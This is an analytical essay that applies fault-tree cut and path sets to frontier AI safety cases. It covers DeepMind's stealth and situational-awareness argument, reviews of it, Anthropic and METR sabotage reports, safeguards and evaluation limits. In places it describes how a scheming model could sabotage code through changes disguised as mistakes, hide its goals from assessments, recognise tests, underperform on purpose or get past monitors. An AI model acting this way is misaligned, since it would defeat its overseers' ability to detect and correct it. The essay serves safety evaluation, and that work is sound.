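DeepMind had already tested for both abilities, so the new argument would need no new kind of evidence, but it would fail if one finding were lost. Under DeepMind's premise, a model that acquires situational awareness still can't cause the harm as long as it lacks stealth, whereas under the reviewers' premise it can. The reviewers also point out that awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, such as planning, make a product more useful, so DeepMind will be working to improve the abilities whose absence it relies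 on. The case covers only immediate successors within four months, and the reviewers wanted measurable conditions under which it would lapse.

But the objections don't quite support the tree A ∨ H. In nearly all of them, the model has one ability and gets help with the other from outside. Let I mean that the deployment gives the model the information it would otherwise have to discover, and W that oversight is weak or willing enough for the model to have no need to hide. A misaligned model then needs A or I, and also H or W:

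Φ = (A ∨ I) ∧ (H ∨ W)

| What a misaligned model needs | Minimal cut sets | Minimal path sets |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities | {A, H} | {A}, {H} |
| Either ability | {A}, {H} | {A, H} |
| Each ability or its substitute | {A, H}, {A, W}, {I, H}, {I, W} | {A, I}, {H, W} |

On the last reading, {A, H} is not a path set, because a model with neither ability could still cause the harm if its users supplied the information and nobody was watching. So replacing "or" with "and" isn't enough. It also isn't strictly required, because DeepMind could rely on the model's lack of stealth alone if it also showed that oversight works, or on its lack of awareness alone if it also showed that the deployment doesn't supply the information the model can't find out.

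Barrett and colleagues come close to this elsewhere in the review. They say that the environment can partly supply both abilities, for instance when software around the model chains together steps that look harmless one at a time, and they ask DeepMind to justify its thresholds against an explicit description of the deployed system. One of their first doubts was that a model doesn't need stealth where nobody monitors it effectively. They also found it unclear whether they were reading an inability argument or a control argument. Their uncertainty was justified, because in the scheme of Clymer and colleagues an inability argument should hold even on an unmonitored server, but the premise about stealth depends on monitoring.

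If stealth is necessary only because of one organization's oversight, it may not be necessary at another. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reuse DeepMind's case as a component in the decision of a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write product code. Part of their analysis concerns "withdrawing the inherited oversight warrant", where a warrant is the justification for a step in an argument. Even if Google's oversight is good enough to make stealth necessary at Google, that is not evidence that stealth is necessary at the robotics company.

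The reviewers probably overstate slightly how completely the substitutes can replace situational awareness. They report that DeepMind counts three things as situational awareness: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts towards an end, and seeking new ones. A prompt can supply the facts, but a model that couldn't use them would gain little from having them, so "no situational awareness at all" is probably too strong.

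In one route on the reviewers' own list, a misaligned model quietly weakens safety software so that a more capable successor can exploit the gaps. They judge awareness "likely necessary" for deliberate sabotage of this kind, but stealth generally unnecessary because people couldn't reliably check the volume of code such models produce. They also accept that Cotra's report supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, though it doesn't specify how much. On this evidence, {A} is a more plausible path set for scheming than {H}, provided that the threshold for A is low enough.

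DeepMind itself had listed several ways a model might not need top human-level stealth. The model could be so good at coding or hacking that its overseers couldn't follow what it did, much like the route through C in the example. It could act faster than people can react, have many more opportunities than any employee, or work under weaker oversight because strong oversight is expensive. The reviewers object that the case lists these doubts and then proceeds without resolving them.

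### Accidents as evidence about scheming

The stealth threshold depends on the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for this claim, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph with the analogy to staff. They also offer two counterexamples to the claim.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty configuration update, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. Nobody in either company was hiding anything. The reviewers attribute both incidents to access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary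 controls.

The Knight Capital case is weaker than it looks. DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold, though CrowdStrike's outage does meet the definition.

One real case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, and as worded, the claim about humans under default oversight is false. It is less clear whether the case refutes anything about scheming. Engineers make an enormous number of changes, a few of them are harmful, and people remember the one that got through by luck. A model trying to cause an outage couldn't count on that luck. It would have to find a harmful change in advance, judge that reviewers would accept it, and leave no sign of its purpose in its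 notes or earlier attempts. An engineer who makes an honest mistake has no purpose to conceal, so we learn little from his case about how much concealment a schemer needs.

Still, the accidents show that a single accepted change can be enough, and that review sometimes lets one through. A schemer could submit a change that looks like an ordinary mistake. It would need to avoid detection only until the change took effect, which took minutes at Knight Capital, and discovery afterwards would not undo the damage. This requires much less stealth than hiding a long campaign from attentive colleagues. A schemer would still need some stealth, but the cases are evidence against setting the threshold at the top human level.

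Barrett and colleagues mention a better example, the French bank Société Générale, only in passing. A trader there deliberately hid very large unauthorised positions while under ordinary oversight, and the bank lost billions of euros when it closed them in 2008. DeepMind could reply that the trader must have been exceptionally good at hiding things. But unless it can define "top human-level stealth" without looking at who succeeded, that reply makes the premise true by definition. The reviewers observe that the case never defines the term precisely.

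DeepMind's best defence against the accident cases is that its argument was about scheming. The paper repeatedly refers to severe harm via scheming, and its abstract says "almost certainly incapable". But the headline claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which is broader. The reviewers asked Phuong about the claim before they began and understood the breadth to be intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If they understood correctly, harms without scheming are in scope and the counterexamples are fair.

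Whether one negative finding is enough depends heavily on how the top event is worded. If the event is severe harm via scheming, some stealth and probably some awareness are necessary almost by definition, since scheming is covert and strategic. The dispute is then about thresholds, and a model that causes harm openly with its managers' approval is not a counterexample. If the event is severe harm of any kind, neither ability is necessary. The reviewers describe cases in which an employee's mistake, such as granting a model far too many permissions, leads to severe harm by a model with no stealth, no awareness and perhaps no unintended goal. When the tree includes such accidents as a separate route, even the absence of both abilities is not a path set. Narrowing the headline claim, which the reviewers also recommend, would strengthen DeepMind's argument more than changing the "or" to an "and".

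### Two barriers, and how well the tests supported them

If DeepMind is right that scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness, showing that a model lacks either one is enough to rule out scheming. The argument offers evidence that the model lacks both, so if the model turned out to have situational awareness after all, its lack of stealth would still block the only minimal cut set. The "or" in the diagram is therefore a strength, though it is easy to misread as a weakness. However, the two findings may not be independent, because both come from tests of the same model, and a model that deliberately underperformed could invalidate both at once.

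The reviewers' second objection to the "or" doesn't depend on any counterexample. The guidance for their method of laying out claims, arguments and evidence discourages disjunctive arguments, because in many cases adequate confidence requires both subclaims. This advice is about doubtful evidence, so it applies even where either absence alone would be enough if one could be sure of it.

A safety case may include negative findings on two abilities for two different reasons. If the harm requires both abilities, one finding is enough to rule it out, and the second is a backup in case the first is wrong. If either ability is enough for the harm, the argument needs both findings and fails if either one is wrong. The claim "the model lacks both" reads the same in both situations, so the safety case should also state which one it assumes.

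Two members of the team judged each test result by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They considered numerical ratings too subjective, so they graded the evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grade |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate confirmation |
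| It lacks top human-level stealth of the kind that matters in deployment | Weak confirmation |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviours that the tasks measure | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks basic situational awareness of the kind that matters in deployment | Weak confirmation |

Only the deployment claims correspond to leaves of the tree. A model's performance on DeepMind's tasks is evidence about A and H but is not a prerequisite for any harm. The reviewers gave low grades partly because of the tests themselves (nine of the eleven awareness tasks depend on noticing that a configuration file needs changing) and partly because the tests mainly substituted the model alone for the deployed system, which includes tools, memory and other software.

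The grades are the judgement of a small team that was looking for faults, and the team found the process of grading more valuable than the grades. It is also unclear whether DeepMind ever relied on the case to release anything. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was a basis for deployment or a piece of research, and they applied the stricter standard. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. As research, the case worked rather well, because its structure was clear enough for outsiders to find the step they disagreed with.

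### Both abilities in later Gemini reports

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (July 2025) states that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the company's critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Deceptive alignment was one of the four areas tested. According to the report, the model "showed some ability in all four areas", so "absent" here means "below a threshold".

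Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) repeats the premise that a model needs both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth. It ties the premise to the three threats the company considers important (sabotage of code, research and decisions) rather than to "severe harm" in general. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the relevant level.

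The same report applies this argument to Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. This positive finding about a disposition falls well short of a lasting unintended goal, but makes it harder to rely on the absence of G. Google DeepMind nevertheless judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness. Both abilities were below the threshold, so the reasoning satisfies DeepMind's own "or" condition and the "and" condition that reviewers later demanded, but it doesn't address the substitutes.

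The outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage in several steps. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause catastrophic harm this way on its own. Skill at sabotage is separate from both of the other abilities. If it is necessary for that route, its absence is a further barrier, which would remain even if the model had good hiding places and helpful prompts.

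The November report says that severe harm needs top human-level stealth, but it sets a lower bar when it defines the first misalignment level by the ability to get round "basic oversight mechanisms". A model would presumably reach that level well before it matched the most skilled humans. It is better to set the bar too low than too high, and doing so answers part of the objection about thresholds.

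Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) keeps this definition and turns it into a "tracked" level, a new category for significant risks that may arise below the critical levels. To reach this level, a model must have enough situational awareness and enough stealth that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model with plenty of one ability and very little of the other would apparently stay below it. The framework treats a model below all its levels as an acceptable risk, so the lack of one ability can now be enough to find the misalignment risk acceptable, which was not the case under the illustrative levels of September 2025.

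Even if a model does reach the tracked level, the framework allows the company to accept the risk when it judges the model very unlikely to have the dispositions that significant harm through misalignment would require. In path set terms, the framework treats each of {A}, {H} and {G} as enough on its own for this kind of risk.

The framework also describes a critical capability level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. The phrase suggests there is only one such set. Where two paths need different capabilities, there are two minimal sets, and a model can fall short of one while meeting the other. The framework partly addresses this by setting separate levels for separate kinds of risk, but someone still has to check the assumption that each kind has only one minimal set.

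On substitution, Google DeepMind says it seeks to test models with appropriate scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent) and other aids, to assess the systems people are likely to build with them. Done well, such testing would cover much of I, the information and tools that a deployment supplies. It would not cover W, whether anyone is watching the model closely, because W, like M, is a fact about people.

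## Which combinations of findings would rule out harm

A developer can choose from six minimal path sets in the example tree. Each blocks all three routes, so logically one is as good as another. In practice, some need only evidence about the model, while others depend on who is using it.

| What must be absent | Minimal path sets | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities only | {A, C, K}, {H, C, K} | Capability tests, and for K also a measure of what people manage without the model |
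| A disposition and a capability | {G, K} | Alignment assessments, and the same work on K |
| A malicious user, and something about the model | {G, M}, {A, C, M}, {H, C, M} | Checks on users and security, plus tests of the model |

The capability-only sets are inability arguments. Each needs three negative findings, but testers know roughly how to look for all three, and an outside institute with access to the model can repeat the work. These sets also hold wherever the model is run. That matters most when anyone can download the weights, because a developer can't effectively take such a model offline once people have copied it (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI*). But these sets don't last, because customers pay for models that program well and know a lot, so developers keep moving towards C and K even if they want neither.

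{G, K} needs one fewer finding, but one of its findings is a claim about the model's aims. Evidence for that claim comes from watching the model in many situations, and Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this evidence can mislead. People may use the model in situations unlike those evaluators tried. Some user may also eventually supply a rare input that evaluators never sampled, which Clymer and colleagues call a black swan. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which brings methods from older safety-critical industries to AI, has a case study that likewise combines aims and capabilities. It covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

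A public chatbot with millions of users has almost certainly attracted someone who means harm, so its developer can disregard the three sets that contain M. Those sets are worth considering when few people have access to the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a model called Model 2, which the company has no current plans to release externally. For a model kept in-house, M stands for a dishonest employee or a thief with a copy of the weights, so the evidence about M has to come from the people who run the company's hiring and security.

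In Clymer and colleagues' procedure for a whole safety case, the developer first describes the deployed system (the models together with the software and people around them) and lists the unacceptable outcomes. The developer then sets out the assumptions about the setting, for example that the weights are secure and that companies with permission to train the model further will follow the terms of service. After these steps, the developer divides the system into parts, asks how each part alone could cause one of those outcomes, and finally asks what the parts could do together.

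That last question is easy to miss when people test models one at a time. Suppose one model has an unintended goal but can't hack, and another is a good hacker with no such goal. Neither has a complete cut set on its own, but if the first can instruct the second, the pair has {G, C}.

### What "the model is aligned" leaves open

If a developer shows convincingly that G is absent, the structure function shrinks to

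Φ = M ∧ K

Finding that a model has no aims of its own blocks both {G, A, H} and {G, C}. It leaves {M, K} open, because there the user has the aims and the model supplies only the knowledge. Such a model may even be more useful to a malicious user than one with hidden aims, since it does what the user asks.

People often mean more than this by "aligned". In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a trustworthiness argument can include the claim that a model withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its rules. Such a model offers some protection against misuse, but withstanding jailbreaks is a different property from having no unintended goals. Testers check for it by attacking the model, not by watching how the model behaves when left alone. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks than users do collectively. A developer who says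 a model is aligned should say whether that includes withstanding jailbreaks, and how hard anyone has tried to find them.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions, which is the left-hand branch of the example tree. It leaves out threats in which people's intentional harmful acts play a central role, so Anthropic needs a separate argument for {M, K}.

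### The cyber inability template as a path set

An argument from missing capabilities needs a lot of detail even for one kind of harm, as Goemans and colleagues show by setting out in full the template that the AI Security Institute summarises. The template starts from the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides attacks into conventional and novel ones, then breaks the conventional attacks down into a list of risk models. In the worked example, the AI model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next skill tier up.

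Write R₁ to Rₙ for the risk models and N for a harmful novel attack. Then

Φ = R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ … ∨ Rₙ ∨ N

If these are the leaves, the only minimal path set is the complete list, because a model that is useless for nineteen kinds of attack but good at the twentieth still poses the risk.

Testing only the easiest risk models is enough if every harder attack requires everything an easier one does. That may be true of attacks that rely on the same skill, but cyber attacks rely on several. Goemans and colleagues list both phishing campaigns and vulnerability exploitation as harms, and a model that writes excellent phishing messages may be poor at exploiting software flaws, so each skill needs its own easiest case. Ranking attackers isn't straightforward either. Goemans and colleagues note that a technically skilled attacker could build an agent around the model that is more capable than the attacker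 using the model directly. A non-expert might therefore get nothing from a model that a skilled attacker could use effectively.

The next step replaces each risk model with proxy tasks. In the worked example, these are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the solver can discover vulnerabilities, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. The pass marks should correspond to what different attackers can do unaided, which has to be measured with real people. Evaluators then choose whether to test the model working automatically, the model working with human oversight, or people trying the tasks with the model's help. The results come last, and they support the top claim only if every step above them holds.

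Goemans and colleagues call the proxy tasks adequate if a failure to score above the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. "Either" could mean failing one suite or failing both. Failing one is enough if the attacker needs the model both to discover a vulnerability and to exploit it. But requiring failure on both is safer, because an attacker who can buy a known vulnerability needs help only with exploiting it, and a model that is very bad at discovery may still be dangerous.

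Novel attacks don't fit the scheme because developers can't write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. For N, the template instead relies on monitoring after release, a promise to revise the safety case, and a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues list two objections: the harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A branch that depends on monitoring is a control argument, so the template isn't purely about inability.

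It also has limited bearing on C, because Goemans and colleagues wrote it for models that assist human attackers and left models that act on their own to further research. In the example tree, their top claim mainly concerns K, and only for hacking. The automated tests provide evidence about C, but a safety case that uses them for C needs a different threshold, because a model acting alone has no human to make up for its weaknesses.

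The AI Security Institute recommends the argument only for systems with low enough capability. When results are near the danger threshold, it questions whether the tests represent real attacks, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Developers of more capable systems will need to argue from safeguards as well.

### What positive findings take away

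When testers find that a prerequisite is present, no path set that contains it can be used to rule out harm, and no new path sets replace those lost. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, as if putting the system on trial. The prosecution tries to show that every prerequisite in a cut set is present, and each one it establishes leaves the defence with fewer path sets.

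| Found to be present | Minimal path sets that remain |
|---|---|
| A | {G, M}, {G, K}, {H, C, M}, {H, C, K} |
| G | {A, C, M}, {A, C, K}, {H, C, M}, {H, C, K} |
| M | {G, K}, {A, C, K}, {H, C, K} |
| K | {G, M}, {A, C, M}, {H, C, M} |
| C | {G, M}, {G, K} |
| C and K | {G, M} |
| C, K and M | None |

If C is present, it eliminates four of the six sets, more than any other finding would. Both remaining sets require G to be absent, so the developer must address what the model aims at. If K is also present, only {G, M} remains, and a company releasing a model to the public can't use that set.

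Harm is slightly harder to rule out once the tree includes the route {C, M}, in which a user tells a capable model to break into something. If C is found, {G, M} is then the only remaining path set that would rule out harm, whether or not K is present.

OpenAI has reported such a finding for its model Astra. In August 2026 it was slowing Astra's release because, Axios reported, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level has C under any plausible threshold. Any argument that Astra can't contribute to large-scale harm therefore has to be about its dispositions, its users or its safeguards.

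The evidence on K is more divided, because K covers many kinds of expertise. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* treats non-novel chemical and biological weapons separately from novel ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of knowledge relevant to non-novel weapons, and relied on protections around the model to keep the risk down. For novel weapons, it judged that the model could not yet help well-resourced actors, or help novices enough. K should therefore be split into two leaves here, one for non-novel weapons and one for novel weapons, and Anthropic claims only that the novel-weapons leaf is absent.

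The threshold for that second leaf has since changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says in its August report that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to count the prerequisite as present. The change is reasonable if producing such a weapon requires a substitute for a missing expert. If substantial help is enough, the new threshold is too high, and a model below it could still complete the route.

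### Safeguards as events in the tree

The example tree so far has no safeguards against misuse. Let S mean that they fail: a malicious user gets past whatever is supposed to stop the model from helping. The misuse route now needs M, K and S together:

Φ = (G ∧ (C ∨ (A ∧ H))) ∨ (M ∧ K ∧ S)

This adds three minimal path sets, {G, S}, {A, C, S} and {H, C, S}, to the original six. If testers find both C and K, the remaining path sets are {G, M} and {G, S}. Only {G, S} is realistic for a public model, so the developer has to show that the model has no unintended goal and that its safeguards hold against the people who will attack them. {G, S} remains a path set if the tree also includes the direct hacking route, with safeguards on that route.

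Like the other prerequisites, S can turn out to be present. The 133 million chats in The Next Web's headline took place with the relevant filters off, so S was 1 during those conversations, and its absence can't be cited to rule out harm for that period. The route still needed M, so this doesn't mean that any harm came close to happening, and nobody has to suppose that a contractor was trying to build a weapon.

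Developers also put controls on what a model can do by itself. Let B mean that those controls fail to stop it. Then

Φ = (G ∧ B ∧ (C ∨ (A ∧ H))) ∨ (M ∧ K ∧ S)

and {B, S} is a path set. It contains neither a disposition nor any of the four original capabilities. A developer who could establish both absences would not need to know whether the model had an unintended goal, which is why control arguments appeal to people who doubt that anyone can prove G absent.

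However, the developer still has to assess capabilities to produce the evidence. To show that B is absent, evaluators must show that the model can't get past the controls, and to show that S is absent, they must show that users can't. Clymer and colleagues say that this part of a control argument has the same structure as an inability argument. It has to show that the model can't defeat a particular set of defences, which is easier than showing that it couldn't cause harm with no defences at all.

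### The case for dropping inability

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control arguments, and only later on the other two kinds. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research tests control measures, predicted around the start of 2025 that "inability arguments will fail over the next year" (Transformer, *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*).

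By February 2026 Anthropic was relying on safeguards for non-novel weapons, but still on the model's inability for novel weapons and fully automated research. The shift from inability to safeguards comes at different times for different leaves of the tree, so a developer can need safeguards on one route while the model still can't carry out another.

Barrett and colleagues go further in their August 2026 paper about a fictional robotics company that wants to use a coding agent. Their draft safety case kept Google DeepMind's scheming argument, which relies on the model's inability, and added branches based on controls. They then found "a strong case for removing the inability related branch". Eleven of their eighteen objections concern that branch. Some of these would defeat an argument from inability alone but matter much less once the company relies on controls. For example, a model that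 recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour could undermine the inability evidence. They rate this objection as high-severity for the inability branch but inapplicable to the control branches. They also thought it incoherent to rest part of the case on an argument they described elsewhere as flawed.

More broadly, they think inability arguments will likely stop being viable for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

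The recommendation is convincing for this case, but it doesn't show that controls would do better. Barrett and colleagues had no evidence yet that the new controls worked. They left open whether four of the controls might fail for a shared reason, and whether an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond. They also gave no derivation for their target probability of one in 10,000. Partly because of these gaps, they changed the decision under study from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing the controls further.

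Dropping the branch also disadvantages the customer. The customer gets the model's lack of A, C or K along with the model, but may not get the developer's safeguards. Barrett and colleagues say that an inability case that makes no assumptions about oversight would be very useful to companies building on someone else's model. A case based on alignment would be just as useful, but they know of none. Without either kind of case, each company has to design its own controls and prove that they work.

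Even then it would need capability tests. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to publish results that customers can use to judge how strong an adversary their controls must withstand. The AI Security Institute likewise expects arguments from safeguards to include some claims about inability. A company that relies on filters to prevent misuse, for instance, must still argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. In the example tree, the absence of S alone blocks {M, K, S} but leaves both routes through G open. The sensible change is to use inability arguments only for the leaves where the evidence is still good, instead of resting the whole case on them.

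### How Anthropic combines the evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 report relies on different kinds of absence for different threats.

| Threat | What the argument mainly relies on | Anthropic's assessment of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the model | No dangerous, coherent goals; limited deception; monitoring and security | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | The model is far from able to automate the necessary work fully | Very low |
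| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards hold | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The model can't provide enough help | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic needs all four arguments to rule out a catastrophe of any of these kinds, because the threats are joined by an OR gate, meaning any one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe. A good argument about sabotage does not help rule out the threat in the last row, which is where the company is least sure.

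The sabotage argument rests on four claims. Claim 1 is that Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals. Claim 2 is that an assessment found no evidence of such goals in Claude Opus 4.6. Claim 3 is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. Claim 4 is that the model's limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace and to carry out complex long-term plans makes ambitious harm very difficult with the safeguards in place.

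As a tree, this is roughly

Φ = G ∧ E

where E means that the model can carry out such a plan despite the safeguards. Either absence would be enough. Claims 1 to 3 support the absence of G, and Claim 4 supports the absence of E. The third claim is about a capability, but its job here is to make the second worth something. "We found no evidence of dangerous goals" becomes evidence that there are none only if the assessment would probably have found them.

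METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades the claims separately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Claims 1, 2 and 4 but was "uncertain" about Claim 3. Its agreement on Claim 2 gives only limited reassurance, because that claim only reports what the search found. With Claim 3 in doubt, the argument that G is absent depends more on Claim 1. METR agreed with Claim 1 overall, but thought the changes in scale and training since the previous model were plausibly too large for that model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the new one.

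METR had several reasons to doubt Claim 3. It thought the model might have recognised some test scenarios as artificial. It also knew of low-severity misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. Anthropic had found the model significantly better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, when told to do so. METR expected further training to raise those scores, but it later learned of flaws in the experiment that mean the model probably performs worse than reported.

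The evidence for E's absence also had problems. METR said the report gave very limited evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do autonomously, and that the main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It agreed with Anthropic's assessments of five of the eight specific sabotage routes considered, and mostly agreed with the other three, which were underperforming across safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and sabotaging decisions in major governments.

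One route to ruling out harm depends on how other developers use the model. METR wanted Anthropic to state explicitly that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that might give the model greater opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. If that stopped being true, the argument about sabotage inside other developers would be substantially weaker, even if the model itself had not changed.

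METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. This record is evidence about the top event itself, and it suggests that no cut set was complete during those weeks. It doesn't show which prerequisite was missing, so it is less useful for predicting what happens when the model gets new tools or new users. An earlier pilot report by Anthropic (2025) had more specific evidence, which gave strong reassurance against routes that need long, highly reliable execution and evasion of detection, and less against others.

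The argument about automated research fared worse. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. The survey was small and its questions coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, so a model might contribute to the threat while below the threshold. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key domain.

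By August, evidence about capabilities had become harder to get. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered increases in capability. A test that every new model passes can't show that the latest one is below a higher threshold. Concealment is also more prominent in the August argument about misalignment. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on, and several later claims about the absence of severe misalignment depend on that claim.

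H and G are separate leaves in the example tree, and {G, S} doesn't contain H. But if the evidence against G is that nobody has seen the model misbehave, a developer who relies on {G, S} also needs H to be absent, or needs a way of detecting the model's goals that works even if the model tries to hide them.

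## What it takes to show that a prerequisite is absent

A developer who relies on {G, S} has to show that both prerequisites are absent, and tests often fail to show this even for one. A prerequisite counts as present if someone has observed it. It counts as absent if the evidence makes the residual doubt, the probability that it is present after all, small enough for the decision at hand. Otherwise, the verdict is "not ruled out".

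A prerequisite that has not been shown to be either present or absent can't complete a cut set or a path set. Suppose testers have good evidence that A and C are absent from a public model, M is present because the model is public, and no test has shown K to be present. If K is absent, the absence of A, C and K together rules out the harm. If K is present, the harm is possible unless the safeguards against misuse hold. A report that lists all three capabilities as "not found" appears to give a complete path set, even though K has not been shown to be absent.

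This middle verdict is common. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

### Every method and every situation

One successful break-in shows that a model can break into computers. To show that it can't, testers have to exclude every way of getting it to do so. Let E be the set of methods that might draw the capability out, including prompts, tools, the software around the model and further training. Then

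C is present if the model succeeds under at least one method in E

C is absent if the model fails under every method in E

and any real test tries only a few members of E.

The contents of E depend on the threat. If E had no limit, it would include teaching the model the skill from scratch, and hardly any model would count as lacking any capability. If people can use a model only through its developer's website, E only needs to include the prompts, tools and documents they might give it. If they can download the weights, E must also include fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.

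Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this makes misuse easier to assess than harm by a model acting on its own. A malicious user can exploit only the abilities he draws out of the model, so evaluators who are better at drawing out abilities than any attacker could in principle find every ability an attacker could use. They think current evaluators are very unlikely to manage this, and that a hostile state might outdo them. A misaligned model, however, could use abilities that no human has found. In the example tree, K is therefore easier to rule out than C, at least in this respect.

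A claim that a disposition is absent covers every situation the model may meet, including ones that don't exist yet. G is absent only if the model would not pursue an unintended goal in any of them. Some testers use honeypots, set-ups in which the model seems able to do harm undetected. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a honeypot can show that a model is misaligned but never that it is aligned. Good behaviour in many realistic situations gives some assurance about similar situations, but much less about a model that has just acquired new powers or new users.

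### From a failed test to a missing capability

Concluding from failed tests that a model lacks a capability in deployment requires five assumptions. The test tasks must require only what the harm requires, the testers must have elicited the model's best performance, and the model must have tried. Deployment must not make the model more capable than it was in the test, and nothing relevant can have changed since the test.

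The first assumption concerns the choice of proxy tasks. *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the usual tests because a model that fails them is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. This is consistent with the rule that a success proves more than a failure, because that rule is about whether the model can do the test task, not whether it can cause the harm. If the task is much easier than the harm, a model that passes may still be unable to cause the harm, but one that can't do the task almost certainly can't cause it. If the task is at least as hard as the harm, a pass is alarming, and a failure does little to show that the model is safe.

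A negative finding therefore needs a test that any model capable of the harm would pass. Models soon pass such tests, so evaluators have to use harder ones, and failing a harder test is weaker evidence that a model lacks the prerequisite. The test must also require nothing that the harm doesn't. Most of DeepMind's situational awareness tasks depended on finding one configuration file, and a model that misses the file may still have considerable situational awareness.

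The second assumption, that testers have drawn out the model's best performance, has failed badly at least once. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime put different software around the same model, the model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. The difference between what testers get out of a model and what someone could get out of it is called the elicitation gap, and its size is unknown until someone closes it.

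From such cases, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish upper limits on capability, and that a failed evaluation alone is not strong evidence that a capability is missing. That goes a little too far. GPT-4 Turbo started at 5%, and a model that makes no progress on easy tasks, even after training on similar ones, is more likely to lack the capability than one that occasionally succeeds. They would answer that a model can pick up a missing skill from the text it is working with, so one that narrowly fails every component of a task might still complete the whole task. This objection matters most for models close to the threshold.

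### Whether the model tried

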